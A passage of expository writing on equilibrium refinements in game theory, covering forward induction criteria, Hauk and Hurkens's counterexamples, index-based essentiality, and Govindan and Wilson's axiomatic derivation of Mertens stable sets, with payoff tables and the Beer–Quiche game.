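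The payoff change that removed this component gave player 2 equal bonuses for ℓ and r after Out. No tremble does this, because a tremble gives c a bonus of 2u + 2d, which is more than the average of the bonuses for ℓ and r, 3u and 3d. Allowing only trembles therefore excludes dominated mixtures of ℓ and r, but it also lets the outcome Out survive.

### The dispute over forward induction

Van Damme's objection that player 2 should expect U after entry follows from a general criterion he proposed in 1989. The criterion applies when only one equilibrium of the game after entry gives player 1 a higher payoff than the outside option. In that case, player 2 should expect player 1 to play that equilibrium after entering, so player 1 should enter.

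Kohlberg and Mertens's version of forward induction is weaker because it deletes only strategies that are not best replies at any equilibrium in the stable set. In van Damme's game, U is a best reply at one end of each stable segment and D at the other, so it deletes nothing. Van Damme suggested in 1994 that Mertens stability might satisfy his criterion, but Hillas and Kohlberg showed that this game is a counterexample.

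The criterion is less convincing if the preferred equilibrium is mixed. Hauk and Hurkens give a game with an outside option of 37.5 for player 1:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 25, 2 | 20, 6 | 68, 4 |
| M | 33, 20 | 32, 12 | 48, 17 |
| B | 17, 4 | 16, 8 | 80, 5 |

After entry, only one equilibrium pays player 1 more than 37.5. In it, both players play each of their strategies with equal probability, and player 1 gets about 37.67. But even if player 2 is sure that player 1 is playing this equilibrium, L, C and R are all best replies, and player 1 gets an average of only 25 against L and about 22.67 against C. Hauk and Hurkens therefore restrict the criterion to games in which every best reply to the preferred equilibrium pays player 1 more than the outside option.

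In 1997, Robert Wilson proposed choosing an essential component first and applying admissibility only when selecting equilibria within it. He thought Kohlberg–Mertens stability wrongly puts admissibility above essentiality. His proposal agrees with van Damme's answer in van Damme's game, where small payoff changes can remove the Out component.

Hauk and Hurkens reply that essentiality is not restrictive enough. Their game from the previous section has an essential Out component with index 0, although duplicate strategies make it possible to remove that component. In a second game, not even duplicates help. Player 1 can stay out, for payoffs of (3, 0), or enter:

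| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| M | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are three equilibria after entry. In the first, player 1 mixes T and M equally, player 2 mixes L and C equally, and each gets 4. In the second, both players mix all three of their strategies equally, and each gets 8/3. The third is (B, R), which gives each player 1. Only the first gives player 1 more than 3, and it does so whichever best reply player 2 chooses, so the game meets Hauk and Hurkens's restriction.

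In the preferred equilibrium, α and β are both 6 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 8, so its index is −1. The Out component, the only other one, must then have index +2. Both components are therefore hyperstable.

If player 2 gets a small bonus q for playing R when player 1 plays Out, the game has two equilibria near the Out component, each with index +1, which add up to the component's index of +2. One is (Out, R). In the other, player 2 plays L, C and R with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, which makes player 1 indifferent among Out, T and M. Player 1 plays T and M each q times as often as Out.

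Hauk and Hurkens conjecture that every game has a Mertens stable set in a component with positive index. If the conjecture is true, the Out component in this example must contain such a set, so even requiring both Mertens stability and essentiality would not rule out staying out. Forward induction also conflicts with the case for index +1 here, because the equilibrium that van Damme's criterion selects has index −1.

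An evolutionary concept by Jeroen Swinkels does better on the games it covers. It selects minimal closed sets of equilibria that a small group of newcomers cannot move play out of, if the newcomers' strategies are best replies to the population that includes them. Hauk and Hurkens prove that if the preferred equilibrium forms such a set by itself, staying out does not. But an equilibrium can form such a set by itself only if its index is +1, so the result does not apply to their second game. Some games also have no such sets.

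### Axioms that lead to stable sets

Trembles are a mathematical device, so one can ask why a solution should survive them. Govindan and Wilson have tried in three steps to derive stability from principles about how players reason.

Govindan and Wilson proved in 2006 that, for all finite games, any solution that satisfies invariance and a strong form of backward induction is stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, except that it need not be minimal. This form of backward induction is a demanding assumption because it already requires that, for every way in which players might tremble, the solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium that results from those trembles.

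In 2012, they replaced it with ordinary backward induction, which requires only that each solution contain at least one quasi-perfect equilibrium. They added admissibility and a stronger form of invariance, under which solutions do not change when outside players are added whose actions do not affect the original players' strategic situation. For generic two-player game trees, these axioms imply that every solution is a Mertens stable set.

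The 2025 paper covers any number of players. It keeps the backward induction axiom, drops admissibility and has two axioms about irrelevant additions to a game. One concerns dominated strategies. Suppose player 1 has only one strategy, Top, and we add a strictly dominated row:

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| New row | 1, a | 1, b |

Player 1 never plays the new row, so the equilibria stay the same. But player 2's only admissible strategy is ℓ if a > b and r if b > a. An axiom that such additions never change the solutions would therefore conflict with admissibility. Govindan and Wilson instead require the solutions to stay the same only when the addition does not change how the other players rank their strategies. Here that means a = b, in which case player 2 can treat the new row as another copy of Top.

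The other axiom extends the 2012 invariance requirement to outsiders who can also have strategies they never use in equilibrium. Govindan and Wilson illustrate it with the Beer–Quiche game. A player who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1 chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and a receiver who sees the breakfast decides whether to fight. In one equilibrium outcome, both types choose quiche because the receiver would take beer as a sign of weakness and fight. But the weak type could never gain from choosing beer.

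If one treats the two types as separate players, the 2012 axioms do not rule out this outcome, because nothing determines which type is more likely to choose beer by mistake. Govindan and Wilson add two outsiders who play their own game. The first can take a sure payoff of 2 or choose between two risky strategies, Middle and Bottom. Middle forces the strong type to have beer, and Bottom forces the weak type to have it. The outsiders' game has only one equilibrium outcome, in which the first outsider takes the sure payoff. If the first outsider does not take it, backward induction requires the second to consider Middle twice as likely as Bottom. A dominated strategy for the weak type makes that type's own mistakes follow the same ratio. The receiver must then consider beer more likely to come from the strong type and will not fight, so the strong type prefers beer.

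The general theorem is that Mertens stability satisfies all three axioms, and that in generic trees, every solution of any other concept that satisfies them contains a Mertens stable set. Solutions are connected, so each leads to a single outcome, which must be stable. In a generic tree with perfect information, the only stable outcome is the backward induction outcome. Solutions can be larger than stable sets, however, and unlike in the two-player case, adding admissibility would not change this.

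If the axioms treat additions to a game as irrelevant even when they change how the other players rank their strategies, every solution in a generic tree is a component with nonzero index. Govindan and Wilson report that Pahl and Pimienta have proved, for any number of players, that the components with nonzero index are exactly the hyperstable components of generic trees.

The main theorem does not settle the choice between Wilson's 1997 proposal and Mertens stability. Selecting all components with nonzero index also satisfies the theorem's three axioms. That rule excludes the Out component in van Damme's game, while two sets inside that component are Mertens-stable. Govindan and Wilson prefer stability because it satisfies admissibility and because players' beliefs stay comparable under its axioms when the game grows. They leave open the possibility that further axioms would select only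 stable sets inside components with nonzero index, which is close to what Wilson proposed.
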